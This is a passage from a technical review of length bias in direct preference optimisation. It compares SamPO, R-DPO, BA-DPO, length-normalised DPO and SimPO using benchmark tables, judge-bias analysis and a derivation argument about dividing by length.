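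The result fits the calculation for the example pair. SamPO doesn't correct for the annotators' preference for longer answers, and it needs larger log-ratios than DPO to express the same preference with fewer tokens. The SamPO models did move further from their reference models, with a KL divergence per token of 0.044 versus 0.033 for the small model and 0.022 versus 0.018 for the large one. SamPO may have shortened answers on UltraFeedback because the longer answer wins at most 56% of the time there, compared with 73% of judgments on clearly unequal pairs in MultiPref. No one seems to have tested this by varying the longer answer's win rate in otherwise similar data.

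SamPO's held-out gap nevertheless fell. Its implicit reward depended less on length when ranking other models' answers, but the model's own answers got longer. A developer who checked only offline pairs would have counted the smaller gap as progress.

R-DPO undid the most lengthening, but its gap turned negative. Ferrara and colleagues read this as an inverted bias, with the reward now favouring shorter answers. That is possible, since at α = 0.005 the penalty exceeds the annotators' log-odds of 0.99 when two answers differ by more than about 200 tokens. R-DPO may therefore overcorrect pairs with large length differences and undercorrect the rest. The negative gap is consistent across training runs, with 95% intervals well below zero for both models, but a reward that measures only quality can also have a negative gap, as the previous section showed.

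The strength of the penalty, α, matters. At α = 0.02, a value from earlier work, the small model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens. At that setting, a 50-token difference in length is enough to outweigh the annotators' preference. The length-adjusted share of answers with Markdown formatting also rose, from 0.62 under DPO to 0.70, an example of optimization pressure shifting from length to another feature.

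BA-DPO undid about half of the lengthening and brought the gap close to zero, at least for the small model. θ settled at around 0.8 for the small model and 0.7 for the large one. The labels alone cannot determine how much of the 0.99 is due to θ and how much to the reward, so the split must have depended on the course of training. Training ended at the same value whether θ started at zero or at an estimate computed from the labels beforehand, so the split was at least stable.

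Although θ absorbed 70–80% of the annotators' preference for long answers, only half of the lengthening disappeared. This may be due to the definition of "long". θ applies only when one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, so any preference for a slightly longer answer goes into the reward. Some of the remaining length may also carry content that annotators were right to prefer. Token counts cannot distinguish these possibilities, and Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the counts measure how much a model's answers changed in length, not whether the new length is appropriate.

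### The judge also favoured longer answers

The last column of the table comes from a small reward model that Ferrara and colleagues used as a judge. For the 8B model, its scores follow answer length almost perfectly, from 4.85 for the reference model to 6.70 for SamPO. BA-DPO scored 6.10, below DPO's 6.52, but the difference may only reflect the tokens that BA-DPO removed. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the judge cannot distinguish a loss of quality from a reduction in length. The ordering is less clear for the small model, where SamPO gave the longest answers but scored slightly below DPO.

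Length doesn't explain all of the difference in scores. At 8B, R-DPO's answers were only 8 tokens longer than the reference model's but scored 0.88 higher, which is about half of the gap between the reference model and SamPO. Training therefore raised the judge's scores almost without lengthening the answers. The other half of the gap, between R-DPO and SamPO, came with 65 extra tokens and could reflect useful detail, the judge's bias toward longer answers, or both.

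The 2024 experiments used GPT-4 as the judge, usually with a length adjustment. That adjustment comes from a statistical model fitted to the judge's choices and, like any correction based on labels, it cannot determine how much of the judge's preference for long answers was justified. A method that shortens answers will therefore look better or worse depending on how much of that preference the adjustment removes.

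### The case against dividing by length

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, published in May, tested length normalisation within a variant of DPO. Their method asks the starting model which of two answers is better, records how much attention it pays to each token while deciding, and weights the token log-ratios accordingly. The weights in an answer add up to one, and the loss multiplies the weighted sum by the answer's length to keep it on DPO's scale. Leaving out that multiplication gives a normalised version. They compared the two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

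| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Token-weighted | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Token-weighted and normalised | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

Normalising lowered scores by 0.4 points on MT-Bench and by 7.5 percentage points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Huang and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because DPO aims to maximise the total reward of an answer, while the normalised loss corresponds to maximising its average reward per token. For example, a 100-token answer with a total reward of 2 has a higher average than a 200-token answer with a total reward of 3. If the second half of the longer answer is useful but less so than the first, averaging penalises the model for writing it.

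The normalised model could also have written shorter answers of similar quality, with the judge preferring longer ones. That would explain why only the length-adjusted score improved, while the raw win rate on the same prompts fell. Huang and colleagues report answer lengths for their other models but not for this one, so the loss on Arena-Hard could partly reflect shorter answers. They also give results for only one β, 2.0. For an answer of 360 tokens, about the average in their data, this is 0.0056 per token, close to the 0.005 of the unnormalised version, so the overall strength was at least comparable.

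A more basic objection is that dividing by length breaks a step in the derivation of DPO. In DPO, the term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both answers. After division by length, it becomes β log Z(x)/T_w for the preferred answer and β log Z(x)/T_l for the rejected one, and these cancel only if the answers are equally long. Even under Malladi's assumption that the reward is the answer's length times a per-token reward, LN-DPO therefore recovers the difference in per-token reward only up to a term that depends on both lengths and on Z(x), which is unknown and depends on the prompt. LN-DPO is a reasonable loss to try, but unlike DPO, it does not fit a reward for which the trained model is optimal.

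Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, a study from August 2025, normalised the margin for a different purpose. They used an existing DPO model to score a dataset and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, on the theory that these are the hardest and most instructive. They then trained a separate reward model on the selected pairs and tested it on RewardBench:

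| Pairs used for training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% with the smallest summed margins | 75.9% |
| 10% with the smallest length-normalised margins | 74.2% |
| 10% with the longest answers | 73.0% |
| Random 10% | 71.9% |
| All pairs | 78.1% |

Normalising didn't help and seems to have made results slightly worse. Qi and co-authors suggest that longer answers carry more of a signal to learn from. The table gives this some support, since choosing pairs for length alone worked better than choosing them at random. But the experiment only tests which pairs make good training data for a reward model, not whether a normalised margin estimates preference better, let alone whether a DPO model trained with one writes better answers.

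### The case for it

SimPO's results are the best argument for normalisation, but also the most uneven. Huang and colleagues evaluated existing SimPO and DPO models three times each. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was about 8 points higher than DPO's for both starting models. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 46.0% against DPO's 38.3% for one starting model and practically tied for the other, with shorter answers in both cases. It scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench for both. So normalising the loss does not necessarily lower Arena-Hard scores. However, SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a target margin, and its developers had searched for good settings, so its gains may not come from normalisation alone.

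SimPO did badly with other models. When Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B-SFT with it, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 40.6% before training to 29.6% after. Their Pythia model, trained with SimPO on HH, wrote answers averaging 15 tokens. Where the annotators' preferred answer offered to send links, it replied only "Sure!". Liu and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO on three of their six models and did worse on the other three. They suspect that SimPO is unstable because it has no reference model, which would be a reason to prefer LN-DPO.

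The strongest theoretical argument for dividing by length is that it puts pairs of short answers and pairs of long answers on one scale, which has little to do with favouring either kind of answer. Without the division, the margin is a sum over tokens, so it grows when both answers get longer. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 0.01 per token, two answers of 50 tokens have a margin of 0.05, and two of 2,000 tokens have a margin of 2. The long pair's weight in training is then 0.12, against 0.49 for the short pair. In a dataset that mixes one-line replies with long reports, DPO soon learns little from the reports, even though annotators may be no surer about them.

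Recent work normalises for length despite the results against it. *Limite 1B*, a technical report from November 2026, uses the mean log-ratio because a summed margin partly reflects length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, from September 2026, also normalises for length. The reason given in *Limite 1B* is sound for controlling the scale of the margin. It is a weaker reason to expect normalisation to stop a model from preferring long answers, because when two answers have the same positive mean, the longer one still has the larger summed log-ratio.

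A developer who wants only the common scale can divide both answers' summed log-ratios by the same number, such as the average length of the pair. The unknown β log Z(x) still cancels, and the answer with the higher total still ranks first. This amounts to ordinary DPO with a smaller β for longer pairs. If the annotators' preference for length is the problem, the developer can also add the extra term from R-DPO or BA-DPO.
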